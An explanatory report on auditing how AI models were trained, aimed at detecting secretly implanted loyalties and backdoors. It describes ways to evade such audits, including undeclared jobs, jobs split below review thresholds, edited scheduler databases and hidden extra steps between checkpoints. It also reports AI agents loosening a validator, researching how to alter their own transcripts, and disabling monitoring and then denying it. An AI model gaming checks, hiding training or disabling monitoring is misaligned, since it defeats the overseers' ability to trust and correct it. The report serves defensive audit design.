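# Reconstructing an AI model's training history from code, logs and compute records

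## How a model is trained and why an auditor would examine the process

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to continue a text. A developer starts with random weights, and a training program adjusts them over weeks or months on many chips. The model's behaviour results from this training history. A process audit examines which training jobs ran, what data and starting weights they used, and whether they produced the model now in use.

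A process auditor checks a developer's account of its training against code, logs, saved copies of the weights and the number of hours the chips ran, much as an accountant checks a company's ledger against bank statements and invoices that other people wrote. Most proposals for such audits respond to the worry that somebody could secretly add a training stage to make the model serve them.

### One model from random weights to release

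Few developers publish enough for an outsider to follow a model's development from start to finish. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence is an exception. *K2-Horizon* (2026), its paper, covers six models and their data, code and logs. The largest model has 379 billion weights, of which about 23.6 billion are active for each token (a word or piece of a word).

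Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. In each step, the program takes a batch of text, has the model predict each next token, measures the error (the "loss") and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The largest K2 model went through 450,000 steps of about 33.6 million tokens each, or 15.1 trillion tokens in total. This process leaves several kinds of record.

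| Record | What it fixes | In the K2 project |
|---|---|---|
| Code commit | The exact version of a program, with its author and time | 17 published code repositories |
| Configuration file | The settings of one run, such as the data mix and the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) | Peak learning rate of 0.00014, after 4,500 steps of warm-up |
| Scheduler entry | Which account asked for which chips, and when the job started and stopped | Jobs under dedicated accounts in Slurm, a program that shares out a cluster's chips |
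| Tracker log | Measurements taken during the run, above all the loss | Eight published runs for the largest model |
| Checkpoint | A saved copy of the weights at one point in training | One about every 250 steps; the cluster keeps roughly one in twenty for good |
| Bill | What an outside supplier charged | Amazon storage for checkpoints, and rented containers for the later stages |

Real training histories are untidy. When the loss jumped during K2's training, the engineers or their automatic monitor returned to a checkpoint and repeated the steps that followed it. Forty times they went back further than the latest checkpoint, and near step 200,500 they resumed from a single checkpoint more than forty times before training got past the problem. A little before the halfway point, they also changed the data mix and restarted the step counter at one. These restarts and changes were innocent,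 but they would puzzle an auditor who expected one unbroken run.

The next stage, mid-training, used the same kind of prediction on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. Its starting weights were the average of four late checkpoints, so no training step had produced them.

In reinforcement learning, the next stage, the model attempts tasks, a checking program scores the outcome, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The team trained five specialists like this from the same checkpoint, including one for web search and one for scientific reasoning, then merged their weights into a single model. The merge took a few minutes, so an auditor who looked only for long chip bookings would miss it, even though everything afterwards was built on the merged model.

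The last stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which the merged model trained on about 330 billion tokens of worked examples of good behaviour. Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model, usually on far less data than it first learned from. Here the fine-tuning data was about 2 per cent the size of the pretraining text.

Many developers reverse the last two stages. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two Swiss models that went through supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, with a separate checkpoint published for each stage. Because there is no standard sequence, an auditor cannot tell from the stages present whether one is missing. An auditor also needs a definition of "stage". *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, uses the guidance of the Foundation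 Model Transparency Index, which counts every identifiable step that substantively changes the model. By that definition, the K2 merge is a stage regardless of how long it took.

Developers may also change a model's weights for deployment. The final weights of the largest K2 model fill 758 gigabytes, and the team also released compressed versions that store each weight in fewer bits. A user's file may therefore differ from every training checkpoint simply because it was compressed.

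### Measuring the work

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per active weight per token, two to compute the prediction and four to work out the corrections. For the largest K2 model's pretraining, that gives 6 × 23.6 billion × 15.1 trillion, or about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Chip use is measured in GPU-hours instead. One GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, whatever computation it runs. For example, a job that used 64 chips for 60 hours would use 3,840 GPU-hours.

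Converting FLOP into GPU-hours requires assuming how efficiently the chips ran. The K2 cluster uses Nvidia's H200 chip, which can perform just under 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. If the chips sustained 40 per cent of that, pretraining the largest model took about 1.5 million GPU-hours; at 30 per cent, it took about 2 million. The estimate therefore changes by about half a million GPU-hours depending on the efficiency, which an outsider would normally have to get from the developer.

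Training an adapter is a cheap form of fine-tuning, and it matters a good deal for audits. In the most common kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, the original weights stay frozen and training adjusts only a small extra set. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the formula for one matrix of weights, W₀:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are two thin matrices, r (the rank) is their narrow dimension, and α sets how strong the change is. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts all 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 has 2 × 4,096 × 16, or about 131,000. The share can be smaller for a whole model, because developers often adapt only some of the matrices. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026), a rank-16 adapter for Google's 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 had 17.9 million weights, 0.193 per cent of the total. At two bytes per weight, that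 adapter takes up 36 megabytes.

Once somebody adds BA to W₀, the sum has the same shape and size as the original matrix, and the finished file shows no outward sign that an adapter was used. Small adapters can also be effective. According to the survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), LoRA has performed about as well as full training in reinforcement learning, and one project used it to improve the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-weight model for about $9.

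### Secret loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) is the research agenda that gave the problem its current vocabulary. By its definition, a model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests and has not disclosed this. That actor, called the principal, might be a government, a company or a single executive.

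Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* distinguishes loyalties by activation breadth and action-space breadth. Activation breadth describes when the loyalty operates, from only after a particular trigger to any situation the model judges relevant. Action-space breadth describes what the model then does, from one fixed act to whatever it thinks would help its principal. A coding model that inserts one particular flaw whenever it meets a certain project name is narrow in both. A model that waits for a password and then uses its own judgement on the principal's behalf has a narrow trigger but a wide range of actions. A model with the broadest kind of loyalty looks for opportunities in every task and chooses how to act on them.

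In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) reserve the term for the broad end and call the trigger-bound kind a backdoor. But they add that both may be planted with the same technique, with the difference lying in how capable the model is. The wider usage is therefore more practical for an audit of training.

The definition depends on intention and concealment, which are facts about people and the past. Suppose two models both recommend the same cloud provider a little too often. One learned to do this from web text, and an executive had the other trained to do it. Their answers could be identical word for word, and the models would differ only in how they were made.

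### The gap that behaviour tests leave

In a behaviour test, a tester gives the finished model questions or tasks and examines its responses. This works well for habits that show up everywhere, such as a consistent political slant, but less well for behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. If the trigger is one string of eight lower-case letters, there are about 209 billion candidates, and a tester who tries a million of them at random has roughly one chance in 209,000 of hitting it. Banerjee and Aarne call such testing inadequate against both backdoors and loyalties, and narrow loyalties escaped detection by it in an experiment by Lamerton and Roger (2026), *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*.

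Tests also miss things that nobody has hidden. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and that the company paused access as a result. The failures arose in situations that the tests did not contain, not from any loyalty in the model.

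Auditors can also examine the weights directly. Banerjee and Aarne think this can often find backdoors that questioning the model misses, although an attacker who knows the method can design around it. A process audit instead examines records of how the model was made. Implanting a loyalty requires actions such as altering a dataset, running a job or replacing a file. These actions use chips and storage, and often pass through systems that other people run. With enough records, an auditor can test whether the declared runs happened as stated, whether any other run shaped the model and whether the deployed weights came from the declared runs.

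This evidence can help establish causes, but not motives. Suppose the scheduler's database contains an undeclared job of 40 GPU-hours that started from a late checkpoint, and the engineer responsible says it was a test of new data-loading code. Records can establish that the job ran, how long it ran, and perhaps whether its output was used in the released model. An auditor would need interviews and correspondence to judge whether the engineer meant to favour anyone.

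Training data can be just as hard to interpret. Banerjee and Aarne point to research on "inductive" backdoors, which a model acquires by generalising from its training examples, so neither the trigger nor the hidden behaviour has to appear in any of them. An auditor with a complete and truthful list of the training documents could therefore still fail to see how they affected the model.

### Four culprits and the records within their reach

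How much a record is worth depends on who could have changed it, and that varies with the culprit.

An outside attacker, such as a foreign intelligence service, can poison a model without breaking into the developer's systems, by planting text on public websites and waiting for the developer to collect it. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 documents were enough to put a backdoor into models of up to 13 billion weights. They estimate that these documents contain about 290,000 tokens, which would be one token in 52 million in a corpus the size of K2's. Because the developer would unknowingly run the poisoned training itself, every log and bill would be correct, and only records of where the data came from would help an auditor. An attacker who does break in can instead train a poisoned copy elsewhere and replace the real model with it. The developer's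 records of chip use would still be accurate, since the training ran on someone else's chips. However, the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, would no longer match the one on record.

A lone insider has more access. An engineer can start jobs, edit datasets and commit code, and may be able to delete entries from an experiment tracker. Somebody else usually controls the scheduler's database and the cloud supplier's invoices, so the insider's safest course is to hide inside legitimate work, for instance by slipping examples into a fine-tuning set that the company has declared. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet such data less strictly than text from the web. According to the K2 Team, one advantage of training specialist models separately is that different teams can do it on different clusters. This arrangement could also leave a few people in charge of nearly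 all the records of a branch that later goes into the model.

The company's leaders control the declaration. They can often override security rules, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews, and they could leave a whole cluster off the auditor's list. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* treats leaders of AI projects as the greatest source of risk, especially where AI systems have replaced the staff, because a chief executive could then have a loyalty built into a model without any other human knowing. Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers. The two rankings need not conflict, because Forethought considers seizures of power and Banerjee and Aarne consider a wider range of attacks. Whichever threat is more common, leaders are the harder case for an auditor because the telling evidence has to come from people the company does not employ,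 such as a cloud provider's staff.

The fourth possible culprit is an AI agent working inside the company, either on someone's orders or out of a loyalty that earlier training gave it. Agents already handle parts of the process that an audit relies on. The K2 Team uses them heavily to prepare data, and noticed that when its validation program rejected most of a dataset, the easiest "fix" for an agent was to loosen the validator. The team now forbids this without a human's explicit approval. That was ordinary corner-cutting, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, describes a more serious case. OpenAI agents that attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face had done extensive research into altering or deleting their own transcripts. They were targeting a benchmark's scoring system, not the training of another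 model, but the episode weakens Banerjee and Aarne's judgement that current models probably lack the ability to tamper with a successor. Where an agent writes the training code, launches the job and summarises the result, an auditor needs at least one record of the work that the agent has no permission to edit.

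## Declared runs and the logs that support them

A declared run is a training run that the developer has reported to the auditor, together with its code, data, starting weights and result. The declaration can be short. Behind it there should be a training transcript, the full record from which somebody could repeat the run. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for governments to verify large training runs and defined the transcript as a set of three parts:

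T = {M, D, W}

M holds the settings, the loss function and the random seed, the number that fixes every random choice the program makes. D is the training data in its exact order of use, because the same documents in another order produce different weights. W is a series of checkpoints saved during training. These should include the state of the optimiser (running averages used to size each adjustment), because a run resumed without it will diverge from the original.

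Few developers would give all this to an outsider. Under Shavit's scheme, the developer first hands over only hashes. A hash is a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same value. The developer later provides the files inside a cluster that both sides trust, where the auditor checks them against the hashes.

Ideally the developer hands over hashes of the settings and data before training begins. At that point nobody knows what weights will come out, so nobody can tailor a false account to fit them. Reinforcement learning complicates this because the model's own attempts become training data, and no one can list them in advance. Shavit leaves this problem open, though a developer could presumably hand over a hash of each batch as it appears. Accountants care about timing for similar reasons. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't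 applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without contemporaneous records and independent verification.

A declaration that an auditor can check needs at least these fields:

| Field | What an auditor can compare it with |
|---|---|
| Start and end times, including every restart | Scheduler entries |
| Number and type of chips, and the cluster | Scheduler entries and bills |
| Hash of the starting weights, and the run that produced them | The output hash declared for that earlier run |
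| Code commit, and hash of the software package that ran | The code repository |
| Settings, loss function and random seed | The configuration file saved with the job |
| Hash of the data in order of use, and the origin of each part | Storage records and data suppliers' invoices |
| Hashes of intermediate checkpoints, with step numbers | The checkpoint files |
| Hash of every file the run produced, and where each one went | The inputs of later runs, and the deployed model |
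| Accounts that launched and approved the run | Identity and access records |

Starting weights need particular care because, as Shavit describes, a developer could cheat by reporting one long run as several short ones, each "initialised" where the last one ended. The proposed remedy is to require every run to start from random weights that a known generator produced from a short seed, which an inspector can confirm. Fine-tuning cannot follow that rule because it starts from a trained model, so its declaration has to name another declared run whose output has the same hash as the starting weights. Merges also need an entry in the declarations.

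### Accuracy, completeness and linkage

A developer who submits a set of declarations makes three separate claims. Accuracy means the declared runs happened as stated. Linkage means the deployed weights came from those runs. Completeness means no other run shaped the model.

Suppose a company declares one pretraining run and one fine-tuning run. The auditor can test accuracy by asking for the transcripts, and linkage by comparing the hash of the deployed file with the hash of the fine-tuning run's output. Suppose also that another model, a "teacher", wrote the fine-tuning examples, and that an engineer had earlier spent six hours tuning the teacher to favour a principal. Banerjee and Aarne warn of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from its teacher's output even though the text is unrelated to the trait, provided both models descend from the same base. In this case, both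 declared runs happened as stated and produced the deployed file, but an undeclared run also shaped the model, and the auditor has no document that points to it. This is one reason Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record which model generated each synthetic training sample.

Completeness is the hardest claim to check because it asserts that something did not happen. In financial auditing, for example, a company can make itself look healthier by leaving a debt off its books, and checking the recorded debts will not reveal it. *AS 2315*, the audit-sampling standard of the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, similarly warns that confirming recorded receivables (money that customers owe) cannot be relied on to uncover unrecorded ones. A larger sample does not help, because even an auditor who tested every recorded item would miss one that nobody recorded.

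Auditors therefore start from a different set of documents when they search for unrecorded debts. They take payments the company made in the weeks after its financial year ended, trace each one to an invoice and check whether the company already owed the money at year-end. They also send confirmation letters directly to outsiders. PCAOB's *AS 2310* lists the completeness of payables and debt among the things these letters can help test.

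For a process audit, this means starting from evidence that chips were in use and tracing it back to the declarations. Shavit's scheme follows the same logic, since it establishes that a forbidden run did not happen partly by establishing which other runs did. But the AI auditor's task is somewhat harder than the financial auditor's. A supplier who wants to be paid will usually bring an unrecorded invoice to light eventually, but a secret job on the company's own chips leaves no creditor with a reason to report it.

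### Who writes each log

Five kinds of log bear on completeness, and they differ in who could keep a run out of them.

| Source | Who or what writes it | Who can alter it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment tracker | The training script | Often the engineer who ran the job | Until somebody deletes it |
| Job scheduler | The scheduling service | Cluster administrators | From a few months to indefinitely, by local choice |
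| Cluster billing | A cloud provider, or an internal accounting program | The provider's staff, or the company's own | Usually years, for tax and accounting reasons |
| Storage access | The storage service, if somebody has switched logging on | Administrators of the storage account | Often weeks or months |
| Identity and access | The service that handles logins and permissions | Security administrators, within limits that a cloud provider may set | Often 90 to 400 days |

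The experiment tracker has the most detail about what a run did and is the easiest to avoid. It receives data only if an engineer adds a few lines to the training script. In Weights & Biases, a popular tracker, one setting turns recording off and another keeps the data on the local machine until somebody uploads it, and engineers use both for ordinary reasons.

A scheduler entry is harder to avoid, since a job normally has to go through the scheduler to get chips. Slurm, the scheduler that the K2 Team used, can record every job and every step within a job if an administrator configures it to. SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, leaves archiving off by default, so a site that purges old job records loses them unless somebody has turned archiving on. In the support request *not enough job data stored in slurm database*, Huang (2023) reported finding only a few months of jobs where there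 should have been a longer history.

The job script, which contains the commands a job ran, can disappear even sooner. *PurgeJobEnvAfter PurgeJobScriptAfter needed* (Senator, 2023) describes a site that keeps its job history indefinitely but needs scripts and settings for only two to eight weeks. At the time, the scheduler had no option to delete scripts and settings while keeping the history, but according to *Purging of job_script and job_env from the database in 26.05* (Nielsen, 2026), it now does. If a site deleted them after those few weeks, an auditor who came once a year would learn that most jobs had existed and how long they ran, but little about what they did.

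Senator's request also shows that administrators can rewrite the history. The site's administrators had edited the database directly to stop its tables growing, at the suggestion of the developer's support staff. Debian's *slurmdbd.conf(5)*, a manual page for the scheduler's database service, warns that the configuration file contains the database password and that only the account running the service should be able to read it. Removing a job from the database would be difficult for an engineer without that password, but an administrator who has it could do so in one command.

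Suppliers have a reason to bill accurately, and the customer cannot edit the supplier's copy of a bill. How much detail a bill gives depends on how the company gets its chips. If it rents machines by the hour, each job shows up on the invoice. If it reserves a cluster for a year at a fixed price, the invoice is the same whether the chips spent a given weekend training or idle. If it owns the chips, the "bill" is an internal report, often generated from the scheduler's database, in which case it adds nothing to the scheduler's records.

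Storage access logs show which account read or wrote which file, so they can help detect training that no other log records. Amazon and Google leave most of this logging off until a customer enables it. Identity records show who logged in, changed permissions or created accounts, but investigators often trace a job only to an automated account that a dozen engineers share. Amazon's default history of administrative actions goes back 90 days. Google keeps its equivalent for 400 days and does not let customers switch it off or shorten that period, which makes it unusually useful for investigating a company's own leaders.

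Agreement between the tracker, scheduler and storage logs adds little assurance if one administrator controls all three systems, because that person could falsify all the logs. Auditors who follow the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) check for separation of these duties, a record of everyone who has opened the logs, and clocks that agree across systems, which auditors need to match a scheduler entry to a login. They also take a list of models from the registries and experiment trackers and cross-check it against training-job logs and deployment pipelines. This comes close to testing whether the list is complete, and it covers fine-tuned models. However, the guidelines leave retention to company policy and applicable regulations, and call for write-once or append-only storage of training logs only "where feasible".

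A record can deteriorate without any human intending it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to disable monitoring. One had switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team, and the other had removed a monitoring integration and then denied it.

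### Making changes to a log visible

Tamper-evident logging makes it hard to change an old entry without leaving evidence. The simplest version is a hash chain. The logging program computes a hash of the first entry, then computes each later hash from the new entry and the previous hash together:

h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2)

h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

If somebody later changes the number of chips in entry 2, h₂ and every later hash will no longer match. Deleting the entry has the same effect. But anyone who controls the whole log can make the change and recompute the hashes from h₂ onward in seconds, and the new chain will show no sign of it.

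The remedy is for the company to send the latest hash to somebody outside it at regular intervals. If an auditor received h₃ on Monday and the company's log gives a different h₃ on Friday, somebody has changed one of the first three entries. The auditor needs only the 32-byte hash, not the entries. Several recipients are better than one, because a company could otherwise keep two versions of the log and show each auditor a different one.

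A Merkle tree makes these checks less work. The program hashes the entries, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until a single value, the root, remains. To show that one entry belongs to a log of 1,048,576 entries, the company supplies that entry and 20 hashes totaling 640 bytes, from which the auditor recomputes the root. With a chain, the auditor would have to go through every later entry. The company can also keep the other entries private, and can prove with a similarly short list of hashes that today's log contains all of yesterday's.

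Banerjee and Aarne recommend this general sort of storage for training data, including write-once drives and blockchain-based systems, with copies in separate places and regular re-hashing. They would also require more than one person to approve any change to a dataset, and would log every filter and transformation the developer applies. For the model itself, they consider saving a record at every training step, which might include the weights before and after, the gradients (the computed corrections), the optimiser state and the batch of data. They concede that this would probably create a major storage bottleneck. For the largest K2 model, saving the 758 gigabytes of weights at each of 450,000 steps would take about 341 petabytes. Keeping a checkpoint every 5,000 steps, roughly as the K2 cluster does, takes about 68 terabytes for the weights. A hash of the weights at every step would take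 only 14.4 megabytes, but nobody can recover weights from a hash, so it is useful only for checking a copy that somebody still has or can reproduce exactly.

All of this protects only entries that already exist. If an engineer starts a job in a way that bypasses the logging program, the job gets no entry and the chain shows no gap. The chain also protects false entries from alteration, just as it protects true ones. If the program writes a regular "heartbeat" entry, such as one every minute, turning it off leaves a visible gap, but heartbeats don't reveal a job that bypasses the program.

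To force a log entry, the system has to make it a condition of getting something the job needs. For example, a scheduler could withhold chips until it receives a signed declaration. Shavit would build the condition into the chip, whose built-in software would save part of the weights at random moments. In one version, the chip could not resume work until a trusted server had acknowledged a hash of the saved weights. But Shavit designed this for very large training runs and says it does not extend to small-scale training, which would include most fine-tuning.

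### Signed builds and signed models

Software companies have a related problem, because a customer who downloads a program cannot see whether it came from the published code. Their main tool is the digital signature, which the signer creates for a file using a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file.

Three schemes apply this to different parts of the process. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how trustworthy a build record is. At level 1, a record of the build exists. At level 2, a hosted build service signs it, and at level 3 the service also keeps the signing key out of reach of the people whose code it builds. With in-toto, a project's owner signs a plan that lists each step and who may perform it. Whoever performs a step signs the hashes of its input and output files, and a checking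 program confirms that the inputs of each step match the outputs of an earlier one. The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing format puts the hashes of all of a model's files under one signature.

A training run fits the in-toto pattern fairly well. It takes a starting checkpoint, dataset, code and settings as inputs and produces a new checkpoint, so the signed record would contain most of the fields a declaration needs. SLSA could cover the software package that runs on the cluster. A model signature alone shows only that the file has not changed since the key's holder signed it.

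Banerjee and Aarne recommend signed records of every checkpoint's data sources, settings and test results. Before a model goes into use, they want several people to authorise it, someone independent to confirm that the file matches an approved checkpoint, and a log to record who approved it, what tests it passed and how it should behave. Auditors following the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines also check that developers sign weights and validate them before deployment. These measures would stop many attempts to swap a file, but they are weaker against whoever controls the keys, since that person can validly sign a false statement. Banerjee and Aarne also acknowledge that many such controls slow engineers down enough to discourage companies from adopting them.

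### A tuning job that the tracker lacks

In an invented example, an auditor comparing a company's spring logs finds a scheduler entry for a job called "sft-test-7". The job ran on four machines with eight GPUs each from 02:10 to 11:40 on a Saturday, which is 304 GPU-hours (32 × 9.5). The cloud provider rents these machines by the hour, and it billed the company for four machines for ten hours each that morning, or 320 GPU-hours. The job is missing from both the tracker and the list of declared runs.

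The auditor first establishes that the two entries describe the same event. The machine identifiers match, and the 16 extra GPU-hours are half an hour per machine, a plausible time for startup and shutdown. Two separately controlled records therefore support the conclusion that the chips were rented and a job occupied them. If an administrator had deleted the scheduler entry, the invoice would still show 320 GPU-hours that no job accounted for.

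The auditor next needs to establish what the job did. The site deletes job scripts after eight weeks and the auditor arrived after five months, so the script is gone. The exit code shows that the job finished normally, which makes an early crash unlikely. Storage logs, if the company had enabled them, would show whether the job read a late checkpoint and whether it wrote any output. Identity records link the job to an engineer on the fine-tuning team, who says it was a debugging run with the tracker switched off.

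That may well be true. Nine and a half hours is long for debugging, but engineers do forget about jobs over a weekend. The auditor can look for a local copy of the tracker's files on the machine that launched the job, and for traces of a deleted tracker entry, since some trackers keep deleted runs until an administrator clears them out. The most useful step is to search for any later job that read a file this one wrote. If a declared run or a merge used such a file, the company left something important out of its declaration. If the storage logs cover the whole period since the job and show no such reads, the job probably did not shape the released model. If those logs are missing, the auditor has no good way to tell whether this unexplained job of 304 GPU-hours shaped the model.

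### How many gaps are normal

A large developer will have many mismatches like this, most of them harmless. Some jobs crash before the tracker starts. Engineers turn the tracker off while debugging, or lose an upload when the network fails. Counting entries is also unreliable, because one training run can produce dozens of scheduler jobs. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, nearly eight a day, while pretraining its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. A restart after an interruption may appear as a new job. An engineer can also book chips once and try several short runs within that booking.

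An auditor therefore needs to know the usual rate of gaps at the company. The auditor can estimate it by choosing several past weeks at random, matching every scheduler job to a tracker entry and investigating a sample of the jobs without one. Suppose 600 of 10,000 jobs have no match, and the auditor investigates 100 of the 600 and finds a documented explanation for 97. The best estimate is then that 18 of the 600 have no documented explanation, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 4 to 51. That would be a reasonable baseline for later audits, and the exercise might also reveal a team whose rate is three times everyone else's.

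The baseline is much less useful for finding one bad job. If exactly one of the 600 had implanted a loyalty, a sample of 100 would miss it five times out of six. Auditors do better to investigate every unmatched job above some size, say 20 GPU-hours, and sample only the smaller ones, where most crashes and quick tests will be. A culprit who knows the threshold can split the work into smaller jobs. Twenty jobs of about 15 GPU-hours, each starting from the previous job's checkpoint, would use the same 304 GPU-hours as the Saturday job. So the auditor should also total the unmatched jobs by user, by project and by the files they read.

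The explanations need their own evidence, because otherwise a developer could explain anything as "debugging". Auditors who follow the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines check that both failed and successful training runs leave log entries, and that the logging system reports its own failures, such as dropped events. An auditor can use those records to check whether the tracker was down when the developer says it was.

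Auditors can also measure the gaps in the logs directly. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known-bad samples to test whether a data filter still catches them, and the same idea works for logs. With permission from somebody outside the audited teams, an auditor could launch 30 small training jobs at random times and count how many appear in each log. Even if the scheduler recorded all 30, it could still be missing up to about 10 per cent of jobs, so the auditor would need to repeat the test. The test would measure only accidental gaps, because the auditor's jobs would go through the normal channels, which someone hiding a run might avoid.

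## Checkpoint lineage: tracing the deployed model back to its first weights

To trace a model's lineage, an auditor starts from the deployed file and works backwards, identifying which run wrote it, which checkpoint that run started from, and so on back to random weights. Searching for unmatched jobs starts from the chips instead, and can leave hundreds of jobs unexplained. When tracing lineage, an unexplained job like the Saturday one that used 304 GPU-hours matters only if something it produced is part of the deployed model's lineage.

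### Checkpoints and runs as a graph

A lineage is a graph in which each node is a checkpoint and each edge is a run that turned one checkpoint into another. In the simplest case, the edges form a single line from random weights to the deployed model. If a developer starts several runs from one checkpoint, the line branches into a tree. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., 2026) covers trees like this, where every model except the first has exactly one parent. It excludes merging because a merged model has several parents.

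An auditor has to include model merges in the lineage. K2's merged model, for example, has five incoming edges, one from each specialist, and the auditor has to trace each of them back. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a statistical test for models with several ancestors, which returns a set of ancestors at a chosen confidence level instead of a single best match.

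Distillation, which trains a "student" model to imitate a teacher's output, also complicates the graph. A student that started from random weights inherits none of the teacher's, so *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) counts the two as unrelated. That definition is too narrow for an auditor looking for loyalties, since the teacher's text can carry a preference into the student. The graph needs a second kind of edge, from a model that wrote or scored training data to the model trained on it. Each teacher also has its own lineage, which may end at another company's model.

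Discarded runs, such as the steps the K2 engineers abandoned when they went back to an earlier checkpoint, are dead branches in the graph. An auditor should still keep them there, because somebody could record a run as discarded and later merge its output into the model.

### What a registry of hashes establishes

A checkpoint registry is a database with one entry per saved checkpoint. An entry should contain the file's hash, the run that wrote the file, the hashes of its parent checkpoints and a signature. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a training platform that runs each job itself and signs hashes of the files involved, so a verifier can check any of those files against the record.

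Matching hashes show that two files are identical, but not how the file was produced. Someone could secretly fine-tune a checkpoint for six hours and register the result as the output of a declared run, and the hashes would still match. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, distinguishes a record of provenance from proof of it. The comparison also depends on where the expected hash came from, as *Caleta* (2026) notes about software for running models locally. Someone who can replace both the file and its registry entry will pass the check.

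A hash mismatch can be equally uninformative, because changing a single bit of a file changes its hash. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) hashed each tensor (a block of weights, usually one matrix) separately and had to leave out the descriptive header, because a compression tool writes a local file path into it. A registry would benefit from storing both whole-file and tensor hashes, since tensor hashes show which parts of a model changed.

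### The argument from an unbroken chain

Suppose a developer has registered checkpoints C₀, C₁, C₂ and so on up to Cₙ, where C₀ is random and Cₙ is the deployed file. For every step the developer has declared a run, and the auditor has verified that this run really turns one checkpoint into the next. Now suppose somebody secretly trained C₂ further and obtained a different file, C₂′. There are two possibilities:

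- The next run started from C₂′. Its starting hash then differs from the hash of C₂, and the chain has a visible break.
- The next run started from C₂. The secret training then had no effect on anything later in the chain.

An extra training stage can therefore only be hidden inside a recorded run, not between runs. Either the run's description is false or its declared data caused the damage.

If the argument holds, it establishes completeness without an inventory of every chip the company owns, because no undeclared job, however many the company ran, would have shaped this model. But the argument depends on several premises, some much less certain than others.

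The chain has to begin at weights that really are random. Shavit's rule about seeds covers this for a company that trains from scratch. A company that builds on another developer's open model can trace the chain back only to that release, and any loyalty already in the release carries over to the company's model.

Verifying the edges is harder. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, proposes that the developer put the checkpoints, settings and data order into a Merkle tree and sign the root. Berghoff also found that an attacker can declare an ordinary number of steps between two checkpoints while taking many more, on poisoned data. Every hash will still match, and the auditor can detect the extra steps only by repeating that segment of training. The auditor could concentrate on segments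 where the weights moved unusually far, but the attacker could alter neighbouring checkpoints to smooth out the change. About 168 billion tokens of training lie between two of the checkpoints that the K2 cluster keeps permanently, so a short fine-tuning stage could easily fit between them.

It is also unclear how closely anyone can reproduce the training between two checkpoints. Berghoff treats training as deterministic once all the inputs are known, whereas *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes most training as too random to check weights against a pipeline, even in principle. Berghoff's scheme shows that the developer used the stated data, but even a perfect reproduction would not show that the data were free of harmful examples.

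The graph must also contain every side input, including teacher models and the models that scored answers in reinforcement learning. Finally, users must be getting Cₙ and nothing else.

### From the registered file to the served model

The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* describes the obvious way to cheat, in which a provider has one model certified and deploys another. Providers do serve altered models, though not necessarily with bad intent. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier audit, which found that a third of the public services it tested offering Meta's Llama models deviated from the reference weights.

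Even when the right file is loaded, a deployed model can behave differently from its registered weights. Serving software can apply an adapter at run time without merging it, so the base file keeps its registered hash while every answer comes from W₀ + (α/r)BA. A system prompt, the provider's standing instructions to the model, can also change behaviour without changing any weights. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. A lineage graph of weights would not have shown any of these changes. The registry therefore needs an entry for the whole deployed configuration, covering the weights, any adapters, the system prompt,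 the serving code and the rules that decide which model answers which user.

An auditor can check the live service against the registered configuration by examining the service's answers. Chauvin and colleagues sent services the letter "x", asked for one token back, and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly, so the test compares averages over repeated requests. Across 290 altered versions of five small models, the test gave an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one about 92 per cent of the time, and it could detect a single step of full fine-tuning.

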